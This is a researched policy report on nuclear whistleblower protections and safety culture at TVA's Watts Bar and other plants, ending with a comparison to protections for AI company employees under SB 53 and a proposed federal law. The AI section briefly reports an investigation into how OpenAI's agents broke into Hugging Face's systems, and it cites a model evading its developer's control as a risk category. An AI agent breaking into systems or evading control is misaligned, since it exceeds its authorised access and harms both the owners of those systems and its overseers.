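| Who did the interviews | People heard | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Conger & Elsea, a firm hired by TVA, from August 2016 | More than 10% of TVA's staff at the plant | Signs of a chilled environment outside operations, and a need for more mutual respect |
| NRC, September 2016 | 136 people, in 17 focus groups and 22 interviews | Improvement in operations, but weaknesses in many work units |
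| TVA OIG, from January 2016 | Over 400 interviews at Watts Bar and elsewhere in TVA | Deep mistrust of senior managers, and fear in several departments |

Most of the 136 people who spoke to the NRC said they would raise a nuclear safety concern, but nearly half thought doing so could lead to retaliation. Many would not raise a problem they considered unrelated to nuclear safety. When inspectors asked for examples, workers mentioned poor procedures, old equipment faults and work orders closed before the work was finished. All of these can affect nuclear safety, so a survey only about "nuclear safety concerns" would have made the plant look much healthier than it was.

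After these visits, TVA revised its analysis in October 2016 to say that security and work management also showed signs of a chilled environment. By April 12, 2017, when it sent the NRC its *Update to the Tennessee Valley Authority's Response to NRC Letter* (2017), TVA had a new plan and a set of metrics, including survey results, maintenance backlogs and the quality of completed repairs. It had also asked workers what managers should watch for during that spring's refuelling shutdown. This was a good idea because workers had told the NRC that the shutdown would show whether anything had really changed.

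OIG published its own report a week later and doubted that the improvements would last. It noted that Watts Bar workers had made 34 allegations to the NRC in 2016, more than at any other US plant. Sequoyah, another TVA plant, was second with 18. Sixteen of the Watts Bar allegations came in the last four months of the year, after TVA had completed many of its actions. OIG saw this as a bad sign, but the NRC's letter and its inspectors' visits may also have encouraged people to contact the NRC.

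TVA objected strongly to OIG's methods. It said the interviewers were armed investigators who reportedly bullied and threatened some people and had no consistent set of questions. NTD had not interviewed anyone itself and acknowledged that its review was not a standard safety culture assessment. TVA also argued that nuclear safety was the NRC's business and that it could not serve "two masters".

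The complaint about methods is partly fair, because investigators who follow up individual accusations can establish that a manager threatened someone but not how many workers are afraid. However, both the NRC and TVA's own consultants agreed with OIG on the main point in dispute, that the problem extended beyond operations.

### Sequoyah, Browns Ferry and the concerns staff

TVA OIG also interviewed operations employees at TVA's other two nuclear plants, Sequoyah and Browns Ferry. At each plant, all but one felt free to report nuclear safety, quality or technical concerns, though 11% at Sequoyah thought retaliation was possible. The few at Browns Ferry who knew of retaliation mostly described events from years earlier.

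These results suggest that Watts Bar was unusually bad and that not everyone in TVA's nuclear plants was afraid. But operators at both other plants described pressure from managers and the outage control centre. Some at Browns Ferry also knew little about the concerns program.

The most worrying result came from the nuclear oversight group, which includes quality assurance and the concerns program. TVA OIG reported that most quality assurance staff felt free to speak, but most of the concerns program's staff did not. In one set of interviews, three out of four concerns staff said they did not feel safe from retaliation. That is only a handful of people, but other workers were supposed to trust them with their names. Staff in both the concerns program and quality assurance said that managers had overridden or ignored past concerns and influenced their work.

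### The 2017 order

The NRC (2017) reported in March that Watts Bar had apparently violated the 2009 order. From November 2014 to August 2016, the plant did not carry out the required check on discipline for either TVA employees or contractors. In several cases, no vice president completed the required form confirming that the action was justified and wasn't retaliation.

TVA had given a milder account in April 2016, when it told the NRC only that its procedure was "not fully consistent with industry best practices". The NRC cited TVA for a further violation because that reply contained inaccurate information. According to OIG, TVA had indicated that its evaluation of the 2009 order was complete when it was not.

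TVA again chose mediation, and again the NRC agreed to drop any fine or notice of violation. Cathy Haney, the NRC's regional administrator, said the agency was "disappointed" that TVA had not completely followed the first order. The terms of the second, in NRC's *U.S. Tennessee Valley Authority, Watts Bar Nuclear Plant; Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (2017), took effect on July 27, 2017. They included:

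- An executive review board, chaired by a vice president or someone more senior, had to review every proposed unpaid suspension, dismissal and layoff.
- TVA had to consider how each of these actions might affect other workers, even if the person concerned had never raised a concern.
- Supervisors, human resources staff, concerns staff and TVA's nuclear lawyers had to take yearly training. An outside specialist would teach the first course at Watts Bar in person.
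- TVA had to judge its nuclear vice presidents and plant managers on the work environment in their performance reviews for 2017 to 2019.
- Each plant had to have two independent safety culture assessments, about two years apart.

The NRC also wanted better evidence of compliance this time. Independent auditors had to examine the disciplinary process eight times, every three months for the first year and every six months for the next two. They had to read every case, sit in on some board meetings and check the plans for reassuring coworkers. They reported to TVA's chief nuclear officer, and the NRC could read their reports. At Millstone, by contrast, the overseer had reported to the company and the NRC at the same time.

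TVA also had to review all its earlier confirmatory orders and tell the NRC about any periods when it had failed to comply.

The order left a significant gap in what the board had to examine. One Watts Bar operator told OIG that managers retaliated through poor performance reviews, small raises and blocked careers. The board did not have to examine any of these, or a decision to take an operator off shift, although TVA could choose to include them. The board later raised no objection to the dismissal that led to a fine, which the NRC imposed in 2020 and then withdrew.

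The 2017 order had no fixed closing date. When TVA believed it had met the terms, it was to write to the NRC and explain why. The NRC was still following the plant's progress in October 2018, when it scheduled a public meeting near Watts Bar, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Holding Public Meeting on Status of TVA's Work Environment* (2018). The audits were due to continue until 2020. It is unclear when the NRC closed the order or the 2016 letter.

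### Why the first order didn't work

Lochbaum (2017) acknowledges in *Tennessee Valley Authority's Nuclear Safety Culture Déjà vu* that TVA wrote the disciplinary procedure it had promised in 2009. TVA then had difficulty getting people to keep following it. In *TVA Nuclear's Process for Addressing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2009 Confirmatory Order*, OIG evaluators Kulisek and Jacosalem (2018) found that TVA had carried out five of its ten promises poorly or had not kept them up. TVA had no procedure for managing confirmatory orders and had made nobody accountable for the 2009 order. Staff added notes to the relevant procedures to prevent later changes, then closed the items in their tracking system.

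The training for new supervisors shows how this happened. In 2011 TVA found that it had no formal way to ensure new supervisors took the class. It created one, but a 2012 audit found people who still hadn't been trained. TVA recorded the problem as solved in December 2015 and told the NRC in 2016 that it had properly carried out this promise. When Kulisek and Jacosalem asked for the evidence, TVA couldn't produce it. They found that some new supervisors were taking an online course instead of the class, and that the training system didn't require others to take anything.

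TVA also told the NRC that it had designed the 2009 actions to deal with the two original cases, not to prevent a recurrence. The evaluators reasonably rejected this claim. Both cases were at Browns Ferry, so there was little reason to apply the actions to all three plants, and to continue some of the actions indefinitely, except to prevent new cases.

The NRC could have noticed sooner. It reviewed TVA's progress periodically and closed the last four of the ten actions after an inspection in December 2014. According to the NRC's later account, Watts Bar had been neglecting the check on discipline since November 2014. An inspector who confirms that a procedure exists learns little about whether managers will use it a year later, which is a good argument for the repeated audits in the second order.

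NTD found that TVA's remedies over the years had consisted mostly of new policies, procedures and training, and that none had dealt with the behaviour of managers at director level or above. TVA also reused old remedies. Its 2015 investigation of the fire plans relied on a solution from a 2013 investigation of flood plans, which had relied on a programme from 2012. If the 2012 programme didn't work, neither later investigation would have fixed anything.

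NTD wanted a new analysis of why all these efforts had failed at every TVA plant. TVA declined to do it in that form, arguing that an inquiry covering ten years tends to identify causes too general to be useful and lead to more procedural changes. It hired a consultant to advise its nuclear executives instead. TVA's argument had some merit, since it already had too many procedures. But the 2017 order, which covered the performance reviews of vice presidents and plant managers, came closer to addressing the problem NTD had identified.

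### Which channel raised the alarm?

TVA has written that its own concerns program first identified the problem in January 2016. By then the NRC had received the December complaint and begun its review. The worker who complained to the OIG hotline had also gone outside nuclear management.

The plant's internal monitors had missed the problem. The panel that watches safety culture met in August and November 2015, and the minutes give no sign that its members knew of a problem. In December a board of senior advisers noticed that the operations department's performance was declining and suspected deeper causes, but saw "no trends indicating a nuclear safety culture problem". Quality assurance staff had found one possible warning sign and dismissed it as an isolated case.

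TVA's statement that these groups could have caught the change only in November and December 2015 is hard to accept. In the concerns program's late 2014 surveys, only 66% of Watts Bar employees thought people could raise concerns without fear of harassment or retaliation. The panel and the board had access to this kind of information for about a year before anyone called the NRC.

Workers had also stopped relying on the concerns program. From 2013 to mid-2016, the program formally investigated 30 concerns about Unit 1, while the NRC received 34 allegations from people at the site. The program may have settled other concerns informally, but when TVA asked 15 first-line supervisors in 2016, 12 did not see it as somewhere to take a concern. Eleven of those 12 preferred TVA's Office of the Inspector General (OIG), because it was separate from nuclear management and they trusted it to keep their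 names secret. TVA has an inspector general because it is a federal agency. Workers at a privately owned plant who distrusted their concerns program would have had to go to the NRC or keep quiet.

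## How often are concerns right, and what happens to those who raise them?

The NRC and the Labor Department publish totals that partly show how often workers' concerns are right across the industry, and how often people suffer for raising them. Millstone, Salem and Watts Bar have long public records because things went wrong there, so cases like these can't show how common either outcome is.

### How many concerns reach the NRC?

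In 2024, the NRC received 261 allegations about reactors, companies that handle nuclear materials, and their suppliers, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. The yearly total stayed between about 170 and 270 from 2020 to 2024. An allegation typically contains one to three concerns.

Allegations were far more common in the early 1990s. In its 1994 review, the NRC counted 1,997 allegations about power reactors alone from 1990 to 1992, about 666 a year. Nearly a quarter concerned Millstone or Watts Bar. Safer plants and better company programs could explain the decline since then, but it could also be that workers no longer think it is worth calling the NRC.

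Most people who contact the NRC from inside a plant seem willing to give their names. The NRC examined two plants closely in 2024. At St. Lucie in Florida, company employees made 75% of the allegations from workers and anonymous sources, contractors made 21%, and 4% were anonymous. At Quad Cities in Illinois, employees made 73%, contractors made 18%, and one person came forward anonymously. The NRC says anonymous allegations are among the least common kinds nationally.

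### What does a rise mean?

A plant's allegation count can rise because conditions have worsened, because workers trust the NRC more, or because more people work there. It is hard to tell which of these explains the counts at the plants below. The figures come from the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, which runs to September 2026. According to a note on the table, it covers only allegations from workers and anonymous sources, but the figures appear to include allegations from other people outside the NRC.

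| Plant | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Lucie | 5 | 4 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| Quad Cities | 1 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Palisades | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Vogtle's two new reactors | 29 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The number of concerns at St. Lucie and Quad Cities jumped suddenly in 2024, when the median for operating sites was three. At St. Lucie, inspectors interviewed about 75 people in operations and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had created a chilled work environment. Most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their own managers. At Quad Cities, inspectors heard from 179 people and found the work environment adequate.

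The findings at St. Lucie also depended heavily on whom inspectors interviewed. The plant would have had a fairly good result if they had interviewed only the 12 people they chose from four other departments, where they found that staff felt free to raise concerns, although most hesitated to use the employee concerns program.

Allegations then fell at both plants. There is some evidence that the fall at St. Lucie reflected a recovery. In March 2025, inspectors interviewed 29 people there, mostly from operations, and found no new problems.

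The rise at Palisades has several possible causes. The plant returned to operational status in 2025 but had not yet restarted, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. A restart project gives workers more to report than a closed plant does. The June 2026 edition of the same NRC table lists only six allegations for that year, so the total doubled in three months. During that time, NRC inspectors were at the plant asking people whether they were afraid, which may have encouraged some to come forward. But the inspectors also found fear in two departments, so more workers or more trust probably don't fully explain the increase.

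Nobody outside the NRC can tell yet how many of the Palisades allegations are right. Five were still open in June, according to the NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received*.

Vogtle, in Georgia, shows how construction affects the number of allegations. Its two new reactors drew 29 in 2022 but only five in 2024, when construction was finished or nearly so. A similar change in staffing could make any plant look better or worse than it is.

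### How many concerns does the NRC confirm?

From 2020 to 2024, the NRC substantiated about 22% of reactor concerns. The yearly rate reached 26% in 2023 and fell to 18% in 2024. For companies that handle nuclear materials, the five-year average was 47%.

Roughly one reactor concern in five is therefore right, in the sense that the NRC could confirm it. The share of people who were right about something is probably higher, because many raise more than one concern. If each concern had an independent 22% chance of being confirmed, someone who raised three would have about a 53% chance of being right at least once. One person's concerns are unlikely to be independent, so this is only a rough guide.

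The rate also leaves out many of the easiest cases, because the NRC normally doesn't count a concern that the plant is already dealing with. The agency mostly hears about problems that are in dispute or that someone was afraid to report internally.

Some unsubstantiated concerns still lead investigators to a problem. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* describes claims that trainee reactor operators had deliberately signed for training shifts they hadn't completed. The NRC found too little evidence of deliberate falsification and recorded the allegation as unsubstantiated, but its investigators discovered that people at the plant widely misunderstood the rules.

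The NRC's 22% rate covers more than workers' concerns. Companies reported 48% of the wrongdoing concerns in 2024, often after starting their own investigations. Those concerns may be more likely to hold up than a worker's suspicion. The NRC gives no separate rate for workers' concerns, so it could be above or below 22%.

Checking concerns seems justified even if only one in five is confirmed. At Detroit Edison's pace of nearly 20 hours per concern, the NRC would need about 90 hours of work for every reactor concern it confirmed. Many confirmed concerns will be minor, but leaving known problems unfixed cost the owners of Millstone and Davis-Besse far more than such checks would.

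### Reports that led to repairs and shutdowns

In July 1993 the NRC's chairman gave a Senate subcommittee several examples of employees whose reports to the agency had improved safety. Concerns about whether operators were paying attention led the NRC to order the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down. At Radiation Technology, a New Jersey company, an employee revealed that someone had bypassed the safety interlocks on a large irradiator, a machine that exposes products to intense radiation. The NRC made the company stop operating it.

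Other reports revealed problems that affected many plants. Employees first alerted the NRC to problems with Thermo-Lag fire barrier material, Rosemount transmitters (which send instrument readings to the control room), and the instruments that measure water level in boiling water reactors. Such reports are especially valuable because an inspector at one plant might treat a faulty instrument as a local problem.

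In a more recent case, NRC engineer Lawrence Criscione took concerns about flooding to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles disclosures from government employees. The office asked the NRC to investigate, and the NRC found that 19 nuclear power stations had failed to protect against flooding. The office's *Despite Safety Assurances, Whistleblower Concerns About Flood Risks at Nuclear Power Plants* (2017) reported this to the White House and Congress. Its title suggests that the concern was still not settled after the NRC confirmed it.

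These examples show that a single report can matter a great deal, but not how often that happens. The chairman was testifying about the NRC's treatment of whistleblowers and had good reason to choose impressive cases. Problems that companies fix internally after an employee speaks up are even harder to count. If a supervisor fixes a valve the same afternoon, the only record, if any, is a condition report.

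Being right also didn't reliably protect people. The NRC confirmed many of the problems that William Smart reported at Callaway, but he was out of his job for almost eight months.

### How do retaliation claims end?

Retaliation was the largest category of concern the NRC received in 2024, though wrongdoing was larger if falsified records and counterfeit parts are counted in it. Many retaliation claims end early. Of every 100 retaliation concerns about reactors that year, 41 included enough facts to suggest that retaliation might have occurred. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had closed about 11 of those 41. In about nine of the 11, the worker withdrew the concern after the NRC offered mediation or an investigation. The other 30 or so were still open, and the NRC had not yet confirmed any.

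A worker might withdraw because she has found another job, reached a private deal, or decided that a year of investigation isn't worth it. The NRC's figures don't separate these reasons. The NRC offered mediation 18 times that year and eight of those offers led to mediation, but by mid-April 2025 only one case had settled and two remained open. Historically, about half of mediated cases have settled.

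The NRC is investigating more retaliation claims than it did a few years ago. It opened 10 such investigations in fiscal 2022 and 23 in fiscal 2025, slightly more than the 22 that Exchange Monitor's *Round Up* reported for fiscal 2019. Over the five years to September 2025, it opened 79 and closed 79. The NRC does not report how many of the closed investigations proved retaliation, which is a serious omission. None of the five significant investigations it describes from fiscal 2025 was about retaliation.

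Older figures suggest that retaliation complaints are rarely proven. In 1993 the NRC's inspector general found that the agency had investigated 44 of 609 complaints over about five years and that only seven, about 1% of the total, had led to enforcement, according to the Better Government Association's *'Nobody Really Cares'*. The figure is low partly because the NRC investigated so few complaints, as it normally left these cases to the Labor Department in those years.

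Discrimination claims have probably become less common. For January 2022 to June 2026, the NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received* lists 88 claims from operating plants that passed the initial test. If about 40% of claims pass, as in 2023 and 2024, workers made roughly 220 in that time, or about 49 a year. The average from 1990 to 1992 was 144 a year.

The Labor Department's figures are more complete. The table shows how OSHA resolved 159 complaints under Section 211 in fiscal years 2018 to 2023, alongside the results for all the whistleblower laws it enforces.

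| Outcome at OSHA | Section 211 cases | Share | Share under all laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA upheld the complaint | 2 | 1% | 1% |
| The parties settled | 43 | 27% | 24% |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 91 | 57% | 57% |
| The worker withdrew | 17 | 11% | 16% |
| The worker went to federal court | 6 | 4% | 2% |

Nuclear workers did about as well at OSHA as other whistleblowers, even though Congress made their cases easier to prove. This may be because OSHA rules on so few cases in the worker's favour under any law. The easier standard could still help workers by giving companies a reason to settle, or by strengthening their case before a judge, a stage OSHA's figures don't cover.

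For every complaint OSHA upheld, more than 20 settled. A settlement doesn't prove that the company retaliated, since it may be cheaper to pay than to fight. Retaliation therefore appears to happen almost never or all the time, depending on whether one counts only the upheld complaints or all of them. The number of complaints that involved retaliation must lie between two and 159, and these figures don't allow a much narrower estimate.

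From 1990 to 1992, workers at power reactors filed 196 complaints with the Labor Department. At the latest stage they had reached, 76 (39%) had settled or had a finding of discrimination. The recent figure at OSHA is 28%, but the older figure includes decisions by judges. The 39% also depends heavily on Watts Bar, which accounted for 27 of the 76 cases.

Workers now file far fewer of these complaints. OSHA received 64 in fiscal 2013, 31 in fiscal 2018 and 13 in fiscal 2023. Total complaints under the whistleblower laws it enforces rose by 8% between 2018 and 2023, so the decline is not part of a general trend. Perhaps retaliation has become less common. Workers might also prefer the NRC's mediation or be deterred by how long a case can take.

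### What happened to people's careers?

Nobody seems to have systematically studied what happens to nuclear workers' careers after they raise concerns. Court records and news reports cover people who ended up in a dispute, so they leave out workers who reported a fault, saw it fixed and were later promoted, as well as those who quietly stopped getting good assignments.

The NRC's 1994 team learned that many workers saw contacting the agency as potentially "career-limiting". Some waited until they faced discipline or the loss of their job, which makes individual cases hard to interpret. To the employer, a concern raised the week before a layoff looks like an attempt to avoid it, but the worker may have known about the problem for months and kept quiet to protect their job. The team thought the NRC should judge the concern on its merits, because a concern raised for selfish reasons can still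 be true.

How one worker is treated can also affect colleagues. Lochbaum reports that in 2013 the NRC found a chilled work environment in the security department at Palisades, where some staff believed the plant had fired two supervisors for raising concerns. Mikusko, a former Palisades worker, told the Better Government Association that his former coworkers were "completely and genuinely afraid" after what happened to him and others, and that he had lost faith in the NRC. Entergy, which then ran the plant, said its managers had responded proactively to the NRC's findings.

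The closest thing to data on how raising concerns affects careers comes from the NRC's own staff, who have two formal ways to disagree with the agency. A reviewer can refuse to agree to a draft document, which the NRC calls non-concurrence. Any staff member can also file a differing professional opinion against a position the agency has already taken.

| What staff reported afterwards | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
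|---|---|---|
| Worse performance appraisals | 75% | 11% |
| Exclusion from work activities | 63% | 22% |
| Verbal abuse by managers | 25% | No figure |
| A move to another job or location | No figure | 22% |

These figures, which Lochbaum took from NRC reviews, cover people who used the programs in 2013. They are alarming but may describe very few people. The percentages are consistent with eight people answering about non-concurrence and nine about differing opinions. They also reflect what people believed had happened to them, and a poor appraisal can have other causes.

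### Are the NRC's own staff afraid?

Lochbaum argues that the NRC's own safety culture may be as bad as the ones it made companies repair. The Union of Concerned Scientists first made the comparison using a 2012 survey by the NRC's inspector general, which 2,981 staff answered, and the 2003 survey at Davis-Besse.

| Davis-Besse workers | NRC staff |
|---|---|
| 70% felt free to raise concerns with management | 69% were willing to use the two formal dissent programs |
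| 21% disagreed that management did not tolerate retaliation | 18% thought raising a concern would hurt their career |
| 67% believed management wanted to hear concerns | 61% thought staff could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal |

The numbers are close, but the questions are different. Filing a formal objection to an agency decision is a bigger step than telling a manager about a leak, so people could reasonably hesitate to object but still report a leak. Lochbaum also states that 39% of NRC staff did not believe they could tell their supervisor the truth without fear. That figure is everyone outside the 61%, and may include people who were unsure.

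Another of his figures appears to be a mistake. His 2017 report states that only 15% of staff were willing to file a differing professional opinion, but in the earlier account of the same surveys, 15% were *unwilling* to use that program and a majority were willing.

The share of NRC staff who said they could not disclose a suspected violation of the law without fear of reprisal rose from 8% in 2010 to 13% in 2015. By comparison, 7% of Davis-Besse workers feared retaliation in 2003. At San Onofre in California, nearly 25% of the workers the NRC interviewed in 2010 thought managers would retaliate against people who took safety concerns to the agency. The NRC wrote to San Onofre's owner about this and expected a plan to correct it.

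These figures support Lochbaum's point that the NRC should have taken its own results as seriously as it took those of the troubled plants, though they don't establish that the NRC was worse than those plants. He also notes that three-quarters of the NRC's senior and middle managers thought well of its processes for handling disagreement, while fewer than half of its workers did. Inspectors who found such a gap at a power plant would probably want to know the reason for it.

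The NRC does not seem to have responded directly to the comparison. In 2018, however, an NRC working group studied fear of reprisal among the agency's staff. The NRC welcomed the report and told staff to carry out more than half a dozen of its recommendations, according to Utility Dive. The group also wanted a neutral way to establish the facts when an employee alleges retaliation. NRC staff particularly need one because, unlike plant workers, they can't bring a claim under Section 211.

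## What would carry over to employees of AI companies?

Section 211 does not cover employees of AI companies, and Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about serious AI risks. According to the research institute LawAI, they thought ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks the employees worried about were not yet regulated. Nuclear workers have this problem much less often because Criterion XVI makes it a violation to leave a known safety fault uncorrected.

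### What California's law protects

The closest thing AI workers have to Section 211 is probably SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) prohibits these companies from retaliating against certain employees for making two kinds of report, or from using a contract to prevent those reports.

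The first is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or a model evading its developer's control.

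The second is a violation of the act's own safety rules, which is often easier to show. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a safety framework. An employee who sees the company break its framework can report that without having to predict any deaths. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises the law for protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. That is correct for disclosures about dangers, but it leaves out this second route.

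A more serious limit is that the law protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A billing engineer who discovers a disabled safety check is probably outside that group, whereas the nuclear law protects any employee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place, so the engineer still has some protection when reporting violations.

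Covered employees can report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Companies must tell them about these rights, either through a workplace notice much like the NRC's Form 3 or in writing every year. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports at least quarterly, except any whom the employee has accused.

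In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) still counted the secure channel and the notices as a step forward. Anthropic supported the bill, and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, according to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

New York's attorney general has also invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a state portal, anonymously if they wish (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

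### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill went to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions, according to its official record. A coalition of 22 groups backed it, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no further action by June 2026.

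That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the House had passed its version and a Senate committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress still appeared to be working on the bill on November 17, when *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argued against additions that could hurt the AI chip industry. It is unclear whether the whistleblower amendment is still in the bill.

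The table compares the proposal with the two existing laws. The details of the federal bill come from Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, and from the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

| | Section 211 | SB 53 | Proposed federal AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of nuclear licensees and their contractors, among others | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
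| What they can report | Suspected violations, and other matters that serve the purposes of nuclear law | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | AI-related violations of federal law, or a "substantial and specific" danger |
| What the worker must prove | The report was a contributing factor | The same | The same |
| Time to file | 180 days | Not set in the act | At least three years, and often six |
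| Route to court | Federal court if the Labor Department takes over a year | State court | Federal court and a jury if the Labor Department takes over 180 days |

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give AI workers double back pay and more time than nuclear workers have. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, employees could not sign these rights away in an employment contract or forced arbitration clause.

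But the wording on dangers has a flaw. It covers a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, a phrase Gitau and colleagues could not find in any other federal whistleblower law. They worry that a worker would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The company could then cite almost any response, however weak, to argue that the worker had no protection. If Section 211 had the same wording, the technician who reported a sticking valve might lose her case because her employer had held a meeting about it.

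Congress could also take away some of the protections California has given employees. A bipartisan draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), opponents of an earlier push to override state laws argued that it would eliminate AI safety standards, and with them a protection for whistleblowers. Their point is good, because a right to report violations does little for employees if their company has no rules to violate.

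### Does a stock market listing help?

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, which brought its staff under Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the shareholder-fraud law that Trevor Murray used against UBS. This protection is useful, but it covers safety concerns only indirectly. A researcher who says only that a model is dangerous has not clearly reported fraud. His case is stronger if the company told investors that it tests every model fully before release and he has evidence that it didn't.

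Section 806 might also protect outside workers. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held that it covers employees of a public company's contractors, as Gitau and colleagues explain. Someone who tests Anthropic's models for a paid contractor therefore has an argument for protection, but the argument is weaker if their organisation does the testing without a paid contract.

Securities law treats confidentiality agreements much as nuclear regulation does. Under Rule 21F-17, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can punish a company for imposing an agreement that would deter whistleblowers, even if it never stops anyone from reporting. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the SEC brought a record number of these cases in fiscal 2024, and one penalty reached $18 million. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC, whose staff are experts on markets, not on whether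 an AI model can hack into a power company's systems.

### A safety test cut short

Suppose a researcher at a large AI company in California is testing whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks without human help. He has planned ten days of tests, but after four days with no alarming results, his manager stops them because the company will release the model in a week. The draft safety report reads "cyber evaluation completed". The manager may have a good reason, such as similar results from another team, or may want to keep the release date.

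The researcher can object to his manager, and SB 53 protects him if his report is of a kind the law covers. He is probably a covered employee, because his job is to assess this sort of risk. It is harder to say what he can report, because he can't easily show that the model is dangerous when the tests that might have shown it were never run.

He therefore has to rely on the company's own promises. If its published framework commits it to a ten-day cyber test before release, stopping after four days looks like a violation. But if the company promised only "appropriate" testing, his manager can say that four days was appropriate. He can also argue that the word "completed" violates SB 53, which bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

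He could use the anonymous channel, but if only four people ran the test, his manager will easily guess who complained, just as the technician's coworkers could guess who saw the valve stick. Timing is a bigger problem. The law requires a monthly update, so his first one could arrive more than three weeks after the release, and the directors might not hear of his concern for three months. A conscientious company would act within a day, but SB 53 does not require anyone to decide whether the release should wait. At the technician's plant, operators have to make that kind of decision about the valve before anyone investigates.

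He could also write to the attorney general, who can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Gitau and colleagues report that companies in this industry often have annual revenue of more than $5 billion. For a company that size, the maximum for one violation is less than two hours' revenue. The attorney general's office would need to find someone who understands the test, and SB 53 doesn't set a deadline for a reply or give the office power to stop a release. The state's Office of Emergency Services takes reports of critical safety incidents, but a shortened test doesn't qualify as one.

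Outside evaluators who test models for AI companies may be best able to judge the dispute. But the researcher might hesitate to call them after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They dispute this and say they stayed within their jobs when dealing with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an evaluator investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Another, Mikita Balesni, reported being told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

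This account comes from Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, and also co-wrote both critiques of the federal bill, so much of the published argument comes from one group of advocates. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell whose version is right. But SB 53 does not list private evaluators among the people to whom an employee can report with legal protection. The researcher may need his employer's permission to speak to these evaluators, the nearest equivalent to the NRC inspectors whom the technician can phone without asking anyone.

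If the company fires him anyway, his legal position is fairly good. SB 53 gives him the same favourable burden of proof as a nuclear worker. A judge can also order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to think the company retaliated, and must consider the effect on coworkers' willingness to speak. An appeal does not suspend the order, whereas a nuclear employer can suspend an OSHA order just by objecting to it, so California's law is stronger than Section 211 on this point.

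### The nuclear system, part by part

SB 53 resembles the nuclear system most closely in how a worker proves retaliation, and much less in what happens to the safety concern.

| Part of the nuclear system | Closest equivalent under SB 53 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator that can act on a report | The attorney general can sue, but has no inspectors at the companies | Partly exists |
| Written technical requirements | Large developers must follow frameworks that they write themselves | Partly exists |
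| A licence at stake | None | Missing |
| Low-threshold problem reporting | None; the anonymous channel is for catastrophic risks and violations | Voluntary |
| A concerns office outside line management | An anonymous channel, but the law does not say who must run it | Channel required, independence voluntary |
| The 1992 burden of proof | The same test, for covered employees | Exists |
| Outside assessment of whether workers are afraid | None | Voluntary |

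The biggest difference is probably that AI companies have no equivalent of a nuclear plant's operating licence. The NRC's maximum fine per day is smaller than California's maximum per violation, and neither would matter much to a large company. But Millstone's owner had to fix its treatment of workers before it could restart three reactors, and that cost it far more than any fine. California has no comparable way to keep a model off the market while a company fixes its reporting channels.

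Companies can fill some of the other gaps themselves. An AI company could record every failed or shortened test in one system and have someone outside the product team rank the entries. This would make trends easier to spot. One shortened test may mean nothing, but five in three months, all just before a release, would suggest that release deadlines were limiting how much testing gets done.

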